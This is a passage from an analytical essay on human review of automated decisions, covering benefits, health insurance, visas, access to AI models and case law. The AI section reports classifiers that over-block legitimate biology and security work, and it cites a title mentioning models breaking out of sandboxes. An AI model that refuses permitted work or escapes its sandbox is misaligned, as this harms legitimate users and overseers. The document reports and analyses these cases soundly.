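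If they found one, the consequences could be severely disproportionate. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the agency reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000 of it, and the parents could prove payments of €11,500. The agency would reclaim the full €10,000, whereas under a proportional rule it would have reclaimed about €417 and left the family with about €9,583.

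Many families could not repay these sums. If the agency attributed the debt to intent or gross negligence, it refused them a payment plan based on what they could afford.

Officials reviewed the flagged applications, parents could object, and judges heard appeals. But for years the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted that the law required the agency to reclaim the full benefit, so a parent could have a careful hearing and still have to repay all of it. In October 2019 the court reinterpreted the existing law, holding that the agency could award the benefit in proportion to the costs parents had paid and had to weigh the consequences for them before reclaiming money.

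*The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State* (Ranchordas, 2024) describes thousands of people whom the authorities flagged, investigated and penalised as potential fraudsters in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt affair, although they had never intended fraud. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

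The risk model explains only part of this. Investigators also targeted whole childcare agencies, without software selecting each family, and stopped payments to the parents who used them, including more than 200 at a single agency. Both methods were so damaging because the recovery rule turned a suspicion or a missing receipt into a debt for a whole year's benefit.

In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the general law on income-related benefits and allowed the agency to reclaim less in special circumstances. The government also offered each recognised victim at least €30,000, and those who had lost more could ask for an individual assessment. The flat payment ignored differences between families, but it was far faster than an individual assessment because officials didn't have to calculate each loss.

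Many Dutch scholars responded to the scandal by calling for a more individual and humane approach to the law. Ranchordas disagrees, arguing that many exceptions would conflict with consistency, efficiency and the rule of law, and that tailor-made solutions should remain exceptional. The €12,000 example partly supports her, since a proportional rule removes nearly all the harm without anyone exercising discretion. But that rule would not help parents who had paid in full and then lost their receipts in a fire, because it would count those payments as unpaid. These parents need an official who can accept other evidence or waive the debt.

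### Medical cover in the United States

Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, lets members choose a private plan instead of the traditional one. UnitedHealth, the largest provider of these plans, used a program called nH Predict for patients who needed further care after leaving hospital, often in a nursing home. The program estimates how long the care will last by comparing the patient with a database of earlier patients.

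Families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. According to their complaint, the insurer stopped paying for 91-year-old Gene Lokken's care after 19 days of physical therapy for a broken leg and ankle, and his family spent about $150,000 on care before he died. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's estimate in place of doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth says that the program is only a guide for planning care, and that its medical directors make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria.

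If the allegation is true, it became hard for a patient who recovered more slowly than similar patients to get cover past the predicted date. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the program's projections. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average over many patients, staff could allow a longer stay in one case but had to offset it with shorter stays in others.

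The complaint also alleges that the program has a 90% error rate, because patients won about nine in ten appeals. The success rate of appeals is as unreliable a measure of error here as in content moderation. The complaint estimates that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,982 refusals would stand.

Appeals are more common across private Medicare plans as a whole, but the pattern is similar. The health policy organisation KFF found that members or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals appealed. About nine in ten refusals therefore stood, mostly because nobody appealed them.

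A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its review process in those years, but the figures don't show how much nH Predict contributed to the rise or how many of the refusals were wrong.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court could therefore examine whether the company had kept that promise without deciding whether each patient qualified for care. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

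Federal rules already required an individual assessment. Medicare's February 2024 guidance allows a private plan to use software to predict a patient's length of stay, but the plan cannot end care based on the prediction alone. It must consider the patient's condition, and a physician or another suitable health professional must review any refusal on medical grounds.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, similarly bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved may do so. Any AI tool an insurer uses in its reviews must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not just group data.

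The Act leaves insurers free to automate approvals, so it protects patients mainly against wrongful refusals. It does not set how long a clinician must spend on a case, and a clinician who approves a long list of proposed refusals may add little protection. State law also does not govern private Medicare plans like Lokken's, or the many employers' plans that federal law exempts from state insurance rules.

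In January 2026 the federal government began a planned six-year trial of AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare, which had seldom required advance approval. The trial, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and excludes emergency care. Technology companies assess requests for selected treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

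WISeR's rules require a licensed clinician to make any recommendation against payment. A provider can resubmit a refused request as often as necessary, or treat the patient, submit the bill and appeal if Medicare refuses to pay. A provider may also skip the advance request, but the company then reviews the bill before payment.

These are real opportunities to correct a mistake, but each company earns a share of the spending it averts. The clinicians who can approve a treatment therefore work for a company that can profit when they don't. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality and audits the companies, and the strength of the safeguard depends heavily on how well those checks work.

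### Access to the most capable AI models

When AI companies decide who gets access, an applicant's words may reveal very little about their intent. A security engineer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it can send an AI model the same question. A classifier that sees only the question has to treat both people alike, as with identical posts.

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable was open to the public, while Mythos had some safeguards removed and was available only to selected organisations. On Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, or using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus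 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice.

This fallback is an intermediate outcome that many moderation systems lack. A biologist whose question is flagged still gets an answer, though not from the best model. But Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and acknowledged that they would catch harmless requests. It sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model because it wanted to release Fable quickly and had not yet developed narrower safeguards.

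Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure averages over all users, the great majority of whom never ask about viruses or software flaws, so a working biologist would have encountered the fallback far more often. It also counts both correct and mistaken interventions, so it isn't an error rate.

On 12 June Anthropic suspended all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US government order that cited national security concerns (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic later restored access, but during the suspension no customer's credentials could have helped, because the company had no authority to make an exception.

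### How the classifiers changed

Software developers complained about the interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them. Customers who can switch to a competitor can put pressure on a company in a way that visa applicants and benefit claimants can't put on a government.

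Anthropic narrowed the safeguards in stages. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that an update had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, mainly for everyday health and educational questions, such as how to interpret a lab result. The next version, Fable 5.1, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in the company's coding product.

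Part of that second reduction came from a change in the rules. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users could now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Requests that the old rule had correctly blocked were now allowed, so interventions would have fallen even if the classifier had become no more accurate. The same announcement describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives, which is different from a reduction in all interventions.

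Fable 5.2 followed in November. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the removed blocks were unnecessary, at least under the new rules.

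Better classifiers have not solved the problem. Fable still diverts penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It also diverts most biology research because, as Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* explains, professional biology and drug development could also serve harmful purposes. To separate legitimate professionals from everyone else, the company needs facts about the person asking.

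### Who can apply for fuller access

At first, Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use its Mythos models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations had access to an earlier Mythos model by early June 2026, including 150 new ones from 15 countries in industries such as power and healthcare. Anthropic has since moved toward open applications, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations to two verification schemes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

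The cybersecurity scheme has three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and development of attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids |
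| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |
| Who reviews the application | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |

Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can usually rely on a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without these can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. Without this second route, the rule would shut out competent newcomers. Neither route guarantees approval, so reviewers keep some discretion.

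An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal that an applicant may be unable to change, including the legal environment it operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It could therefore refuse a capable and honest security firm because of the firm's location or clients. This resembles the problem of nationality in the visa tool, except that the firm can submit evidence about itself and Anthropic considers several factors together.

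A refused applicant can apply again after seven days and meanwhile keeps access to the public models and any lower level already granted. But Anthropic decides both applications, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The classifiers still run after approval, and the company warns that they may block permitted work while it refines them. Some uses, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level.

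A security researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked in the morning and approved after a review the same afternoon. This is one case from the scheme's early weeks, before the present levels existed, so it is weak evidence about how long others wait.

Biologists have gained access more slowly. Anthropic developed the life sciences scheme with the US government and enrolled its first participants around the release of Fable 5.1. At that time, only a set of American organisations could use the accompanying Mythos model. Approval under the cybersecurity scheme leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a laboratory that needs both kinds of access has to satisfy both sets of reviewers.

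OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly offers a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. It considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can considerably hinder researchers doing beneficial work. In cybersecurity, AppSec Santa reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders in April 2026.

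### Where a person could make an exception

In all four cases somebody could eventually depart from the result that the sorting favoured, but at different stages and with different powers.

| Case | Who could make an exception | Stage | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK visas | The official handling the application | Before the decision | The rating shaped how sceptically the official read the file |
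| Dutch childcare benefit | Officials and judges | Mostly after the demand for repayment | Until 2019, the courts read the law as requiring full recovery |
| US medical cover | A clinician, then whoever hears an appeal | Before a refusal and after it | Alleged pressure to follow the prediction, and few appeals |
| Access to AI models | The company's reviewers, sometimes with the US government | Before the user sends the request | The user has to apply and qualify |

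The visa official was in the best position to prevent harm, having both the file and the power to grant the visa before any harm was done. The official already had a legal right to depart from the rating, so adding one would not have helped. Hiding the rating until the official had formed a view might have helped more. In the Dutch case, legal discretion was the first priority, because even a more attentive official could have done little for the parents while the courts insisted on full repayment.

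Delay matters most in medical cover. If an insurer stops paying for a nursing home, the patient has to leave or start paying during the appeal, and a family without savings may not be able to wait, even if it would probably win. A visa applicant can likewise miss a funeral before a refusal is reversed. An exception helps such people much more if it comes before the decision takes effect.

The AI companies make their exceptions earliest, so an approved security team does not have to contest every block. But they approve a person or an organisation for a range of future work, and a classifier still handles each request. This suits professionals who know in advance that they will need an exception. Someone with a single legitimate question, such as a student trying to understand a paper on viral proteins, may not qualify or may not think the application worthwhile, and so gets only the weaker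 model's answer.

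## When does following a rule or a score amount to not deciding?

A British visa official could legally grant a visa to an applicant whom the software had rated red. But an official who never did so, whatever the file contained, would have had discretion without ever using it. English courts dealt with this problem long before risk scores existed, because officials can apply a written policy just as mechanically.

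### The duty to listen

The leading case on fettering concerned grants for gas cylinders. Under the Industrial Development Act 1966, the Board of Trade, a British government department, could give businesses grants for new plant, normally worth 20% of the cost. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million in three years on cylinders costing about £20 each. The Board had a rule against paying for any item that cost less than £25, so the company stood to lose at least £800,000.

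The case reached the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, as *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), and Lord Reid accepted the £25 rule. The Act said that the Board "may" make grants, which gave it discretion and gave applicants no right to the money. He thought that a department handling many similar applications would almost certainly develop a policy, perhaps one "so precise that it could well be called a rule". It could do this as long as it was always willing to hear anyone with something new to say and did not "refuse to listen at all". The officials had carefully considered everything the company told them, so they had not fettered their discretion.

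This duty does not require an oral hearing, and an authority may listen to every applicant and still refuse them all. It applies only where the law grants discretion, so it could not have helped Sharon Pantellerisco or the speeding Dutch drivers, whose outcomes the law itself fixed.

Even so, many automated systems would struggle to meet this requirement. Applicants need a way to raise something the form does not ask about, and an official with power to act on it has to read what they write. If an online form has only fixed boxes and a program issues the refusals, the authority cannot consider anything new.

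### A score that officials almost always follow

Officials at a licensing authority who agree with a risk score in 98 cases out of 100 are not necessarily fettering their discretion. If the score is right 98% of the time, careful officials would agree with it about that often. The £25 rule could also lawfully produce the same answer for every cheap item, as long as officials considered any argument for an exception. The agreement rate matters less than whether an official would notice an unusual case and could act on it.

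In his November 2025 lecture, Sales applied the rule against fettering to automated systems. His immediate concern was that officials might rely unthinkingly on an algorithm's result. An algorithm applies one model to everybody, and there is always a chance that someone will present a relevant fact it was not trained to use. The official must be willing to consider that fact. An official who looks only at the score may also break a separate rule of English law, which requires decision-makers to consider everything legally relevant.

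When Parliament gives a power to a minister, authorised officials in the minister's department can usually exercise it. Sales also warned against assuming that this permission extends to software. Officials may take advice but cannot let others dictate the decision. A court once faulted a Home Secretary for acting as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice. By the same reasoning, a score may inform an official's decision but cannot replace it.

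He suggested that using an automated system could be lawful if the official can show real oversight, has the authority and competence to change the result, and has considered all the relevant data. His example was software that raises "red flags" for an official to examine in detail. The visa tool shows that this arrangement isn't safe by itself, because a red flag can affect how sceptically the official reads the file.

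Sales's lecture does not bind any court, and he put much of this tentatively. He also saw value in consistency, since decisions are more predictable when officials apply a policy consistently, with exceptions for unusual cases. English courts have sometimes held that a person is entitled to a decision under the policy the state has adopted. An official who departs from a sound policy on a hunch can therefore also treat someone unfairly.

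An outsider will find it difficult to prove that officials follow a score blindly, because outsiders seldom know how often officials disagree with the score or how long they spend on each file. Sales suggested that if there are signs of a systemic problem, courts might require the authority to explain how its system works and what outcomes it produces. This seems sensible, because the authority has the records.

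### A letter that nobody had read

An Australian court has considered whether an official can decide a question without thinking about it. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax and interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest of about A$335,000. Ian Celantano, a tax officer, discussed the debt with both men. He then entered some details into a template, and a computer system produced and sent a letter that he had not read.

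The letter said that the tax office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this figure included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest.

Pintarich argued that the letter had already cancelled the rest. If so, as AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, the office had used its discretion and had no power to make a later, less generous decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court of Australia judges accepted that his reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost two to one.

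The majority held that a decision to cancel interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano mistakenly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest. He had reached no conclusion about it, so no one had made the decision that the letter announced.

Justice Kerr dissented. An officer with the necessary authority, doing his ordinary job, had deliberately sent a letter that looked like a decision. Kerr thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could disown such a letter because the officer had meant something else. He added that the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He also doubted the majority's view that such cases were unlikely to arise often. *Automated ATO ‘decision’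 letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Campbell, 2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018.

The majority's requirement helped the agency in this case, even though it sounds like a protection for human judgement. The agency was not bound by its own letter because its officer hadn't thought about the interest. Someone whose application a computer has refused could use the same requirement to argue that the agency has not yet made a decision and must now make one. But if the law allows appeals only against decisions, the agency could reply that there is nothing to appeal against.

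The majority did not go that far, and accepted that its description of a decision might not suit every legal issue. Australia's business names law avoids this problem by expressly treating a computer program's decision as the agency's own.

### The German rule

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A program could therefore calculate a fee from a fixed table if a law authorised this, but it could not decide alone on a permit that the law says the authority "may" grant.

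Even where automation is lawful, the authority must consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automated process would miss. German tax law provides for this on electronic returns that may be processed without an official. The return must include a free-text field where the taxpayer can explain why an official should look at it, and any entry there sends the case to an official. This requirement comes close to implementing Lord Reid's duty to listen.

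The German rule has two weaknesses. It covers only fully automated decisions, so an authority might try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". Parliament can also make a decision suitable for automation by removing discretion from the law, as happened with Dutch student grants.

### When a score is itself a decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the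 decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" creates an obvious way to avoid the rule, which is to put a person at the end of the process. One version of this came up in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but claimed trade secrecy over the factors and their weights. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

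The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that division of labour in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The effects were significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The court concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the bank drew strongly on it.

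The court was also concerned about a gap in legal protection. If the bank alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information about the logic involved that is required for Article 22 decisions. The bank might have to give it but generally wouldn't have it, so two organisations could divide a decision between them with neither able to explain it.

The court held that Article 22 prohibits such credit scoring in principle, even if the person never objects, but allows it where one of the exceptions applies and the safeguards are in place. The court did not say what percentage of refusals would make a score decisive. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), it relied on the German court's description of what banks did. A lender that often approved people with low scores could argue that it did not draw strongly on the scores.

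The judgment's reach is less certain when one organisation both calculates the score and makes the final decision, as the Home Office did with visas. The court's broad definition of a decision seems to cover a risk rating that officials almost always follow. Its argument about the gap applies less well, because a single organisation has all the information. A rating that only makes refusal more likely would probably not count as a decision under either argument.

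Article 22 also has limited use in content moderation. Losing an account that provides someone's income could well count as a significant effect, but losing one holiday photograph probably wouldn't. The DSA's separate rules on moderation complaints apply in both cases.

### Changes in Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The new wording would list when fully automated decisions are allowed and drop the stated right not to be subject to them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, described this as a move away from a general ban. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention a formality.

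Because the three exceptions would remain, the change of wording may matter less than allowing a company to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A person could make almost any lending or hiring decision, so this would make the contract exception much easier to use.

Member states were not keen on the changes to Article 22 at first. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to remove them. The governments agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The final law may differ from the early draft, and the existing Article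 22 applies in the meantime.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may now make most significant decisions this way if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

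The new wording makes it harder to avoid the rules by using a token reviewer, but the consequences of being caught are milder. An organisation whose reviewer does nothing useful can often continue as long as it provides the safeguards. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could set a low standard.

Before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, warned in its guidance on AI that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. This standard is better than the agreement rate alone because careful reviewers who usually agree with an accurate system can still show that they are doing their job.

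Canada's federal government relies less on the distinction between full and partial automation. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019 and revised several times, covers systems that help officials make administrative decisions as well as systems that decide alone. Adding a token reviewer therefore doesn't exempt a system. Departments must rate each system's likely impact on a four-level scale. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The directive still depends on that person doing more than approving the system's result.

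These rules apply to different organisations:

| Rule | Public bodies | Private companies | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| English rule against fettering | Yes | Generally no | The law gives the body a discretion |
| German section 35a | Yes | No | An administrative decision is fully automated |
| EU Article 22 | Yes | Yes | A solely automated decision has significant effects |
| UK data protection law since 2026 | Yes | Yes | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement |
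| Canadian directive | Most federal departments | No | A system makes or supports an administrative decision |

A company that these rules don't cover may still have to keep its own promises about human review. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth are based on such promises.

### A test of real involvement

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are essentially automated but include a person as a rubber stamp. Wagner argues that companies can use such a person to avoid the rules on automated decisions. The person may also be blamed for mistakes they had little chance of preventing.

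One of Wagner's examples is the police officer who searches air passengers selected by an algorithm. In theory the officer can ignore a match, but Wagner thinks this highly unlikely in practice, partly because the police use the searches to test the algorithm. His evidence includes conversations with people who know the system, so it is suggestive at best. He has firmer evidence for the lack of time. He cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

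Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation, including the time a person has, their qualifications, their access to information and their legal liability. He draws partly on guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection regulators before the GDPR took effect. The regulators wanted oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone who considers all the available data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. Sales used almost the same test eight years later.

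Taken together, these sources and the earlier cases support five conditions for real human involvement:

- *Authority.* The reviewer can change the result, and the system offers the result that the case needs.
- *Facts.* The reviewer can see what the software used and whatever the affected person has added.
- *Time.* The reviewer has long enough to examine that kind of case.
- *Competence.* The reviewer understands the rules, the subject and the mistakes that the software tends to make.
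- *Freedom from penalty.* Disagreeing with the software does not cost the reviewer more than agreeing with it.

The regulators' guidance directly supports the need for authority, facts and competence, and Wagner adds the need for time. Freedom from penalty follows from the need for authority, because officials are unlikely to use a power that gets them into trouble. Telangana's one-sided demand for reasons discouraged disagreement in this way, and UnitedHealth's alleged target for nursing home stays would do the same.

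A reviewer needs all five. The Dutch grant officers lacked the facts, and the prosecutor who heard appeals against traffic fines lacked the authority.

Wagner also says that reviewers should regularly use their power to change decisions, and that very rare disagreement with the software suggests they have too little power. Rare disagreement can be a misleading sign if the software is accurate. If it makes one mistake in every 100 cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99% of the time, and someone who approves everything agrees 100% of the time. An organisation could tell the two apart by mixing in, say, 20 cases it already knows the software got wrong, because the perfect reviewer would catch all 20 and the other would catch none.

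### A reviewer who clears 200 cases an hour

Suppose a woman works for a benefits agency that uses a matching program like Telangana's. The program flags households that appear to own a car and proposes to refuse them benefits. She can accept or reject each proposal, and she clears 200 an hour, spending at most 18 seconds on each on average.

A reviewer who reads 240 words a minute gets through about 72 words in 18 seconds. She might spot that the names on the two records differ, but she couldn't trace a registration number to its real owner, as Bismillah Bee did. If she spends about that long on every case, she fails the test, even if she is highly competent and has full authority to reject the program's proposals.

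But the same average can come from a more sensible pattern. If she spends five seconds on each of 195 simple cases, she uses just over 16 minutes and has almost nine minutes for each of the other five. This could be real review of those five, provided she has a good reason to think the other 195 are simple. If she treats them as simple because the program gave them a high score, the program has effectively decided them.

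She may have no better access to the facts. If her screen shows only "vehicle found: refuse", a slower pace would help very little, because she would have nothing else to examine. She would need to see both sets of records, how closely they matched and any explanation the family had sent. She would also need training to know that the program confuses people with similar names.

The agency may also discourage disagreement without meaning to. Suppose her target is 200 cases an hour, and she can accept a refusal with one click but needs three minutes to justify overruling it. Each time she overrules one, she spends as long as she would on ten ordinary cases, so she has a strong reason to accept a doubtful match. Asking for a brief reason either way, and not counting difficult cases against her target, would remove much of that pressure.

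How long a reviewer needs depends on the task. Eighteen seconds may be enough to confirm that a photograph is an exact copy of one a colleague has already reviewed, but it isn't enough to watch a 30-second video of abuse on a bus, let alone read the caption and work out why someone posted it.

If the benefits reviewer fails the test, the legal result depends on where she works. In the EU, the refusals would probably count as solely automated, so the agency would need a law that authorised them and contained suitable safeguards. In Britain, the agency would have to provide the new statutory safeguards, and if the benefit were discretionary, a court might also find that it had fettered its discretion or improperly delegated it. In a Canadian federal department, if the system were at one of the two higher impact levels, the refusals would break the directive because no person would really have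 made the final decision.

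## What do written reasons add to a review?

Suppose the benefits agency now requires its reviewer to justify each refusal in a sentence. She has to write that the family owns a particular car because the name on the registration matches the husband's, not just "Vehicle found." To do this properly, she has to look at both names, and she may notice that they differ. The family learns which car the agency means and can trace its owner. If they appeal, the next official can see that the refusal relied on a name and that nobody checked the address.

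Written reasons can therefore make the decision-maker test the result, show the affected person what to contest, and help a later reviewer find a mistake. A text can do one of these without the others. A private note in the file may make the reviewer think harder, but it doesn't help the family prepare an appeal. A clear letter that software generates after the reviewer clicks "accept" helps the family, but it comes too late to affect her decision.

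### Reasons and explanations

A reason states why an outcome is justified, while an explanation of a model describes which inputs moved its score and can be accurate without justifying anything. For the breast cancer post from Brazil, an accurate explanation would have been that uncovered nipples in the photographs raised the nudity score. But Facebook's rule allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer, so anyone writing a reason for removing the post would also have had to say why that exception didn't apply, and would have found that it did.

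Explanations are still useful because they can reveal that a score depends on a mistaken or improper input, such as nationality in the Dutch childcare model. But they do not establish whether the rule, correctly applied, supports the result.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) uses an invented case to show how a good record helps a later reviewer. A system flags a change to a clinical trial's public registry entry as "material". The rule covers only changes made after the trial began enrolling patients, but the record gives a start date later than the change. The record passes all four of Brandes's automatic checks for completeness and consistency, but a reader who applies the stated rule to the stated dates can see that the decision is wrong.

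### What courts require

English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, but courts require them where fairness demands it. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993). Four prisoners serving mandatory life sentences challenged the Home Secretary, who decided the minimum period each would serve as punishment. He could depart from the judges' advice on the length of that period, and he did not tell the prisoners what the judges had advised or why he had departed from it.

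The House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell each prisoner the substance of the judges' advice, consider a written response, and give reasons if he departed from the advice. Lord Mustill argued, partly on practical grounds, that a court can correct a minister's legal error only if someone can detect it, and a prisoner who is told only a number of years has almost no means of doing so.

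A decision can also look odd enough that the decision-maker must give reasons for it. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases* describes an appeal board that awarded a prison officer less than half of what an employment tribunal would have given him. The board gave no reasons, and the Court of Appeal held that it had to give them so that a court could judge whether its decision was lawful.

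Courts are suspicious of reasons that an authority gives only after it has decided. As Brandes explains, American courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the decision. The US Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that an agency may elaborate on its original reasons later but "may not provide new ones". Without this rule, an agency could replace a ground that a person had disproved with a new one.

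In 1995, the English Court of Appeal similarly refused to let a council replace its original reason for a decision with a new one. Westminster City Council had refused to house a family because it was not satisfied that they had suffered harassment in Greece. Once the case reached court, the council's official said he had believed them but thought they could reasonably have stayed there.

### Article 17, item by item

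These rules bind public bodies, but Article 17 of the DSA imposes a similar duty on private companies that host users' content. They must send a statement of reasons when they restrict a post, a payment, a service or an account because the content is illegal or breaks their terms. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) lists the minimum contents of the statement, which give the user different things to dispute.

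| The statement must give | The user can then dispute |
|---|---|
| The restriction, and where relevant its territory and duration | Whether the penalty is too broad or too long |
| The facts relied on, including whether the platform acted on a notice or on its own initiative | Whether the facts are right and complete |
| Any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision | Whether anyone considered the context |
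| For illegal content, the law relied on and why the content breaks it | The reading of the law |
| For a breach of terms, the clause relied on and why the content breaks it | The reading of the clause, or a missed exception |
| The available remedies, such as an internal complaint, an out-of-court dispute body or a court | The decision itself, in the right place |

The platform must provide the statement by the date the restriction takes effect, which gives it less opportunity to compose reasons afterwards. The statement must also be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) points out that the law sets no benchmark for this, so platforms largely decide how specific to be.

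### Two notices for one post

Suppose matching software removes the Athens woman's video of the racist abuse on the bus, because the platform had already taken down the same clip when the stranger's friends posted it. The platform could send her this boilerplate notice:

> We removed your video because it violates section 3 of our terms of service. We used automated means to make this decision. You can submit a complaint in the app.

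Or it could send her a usable one:

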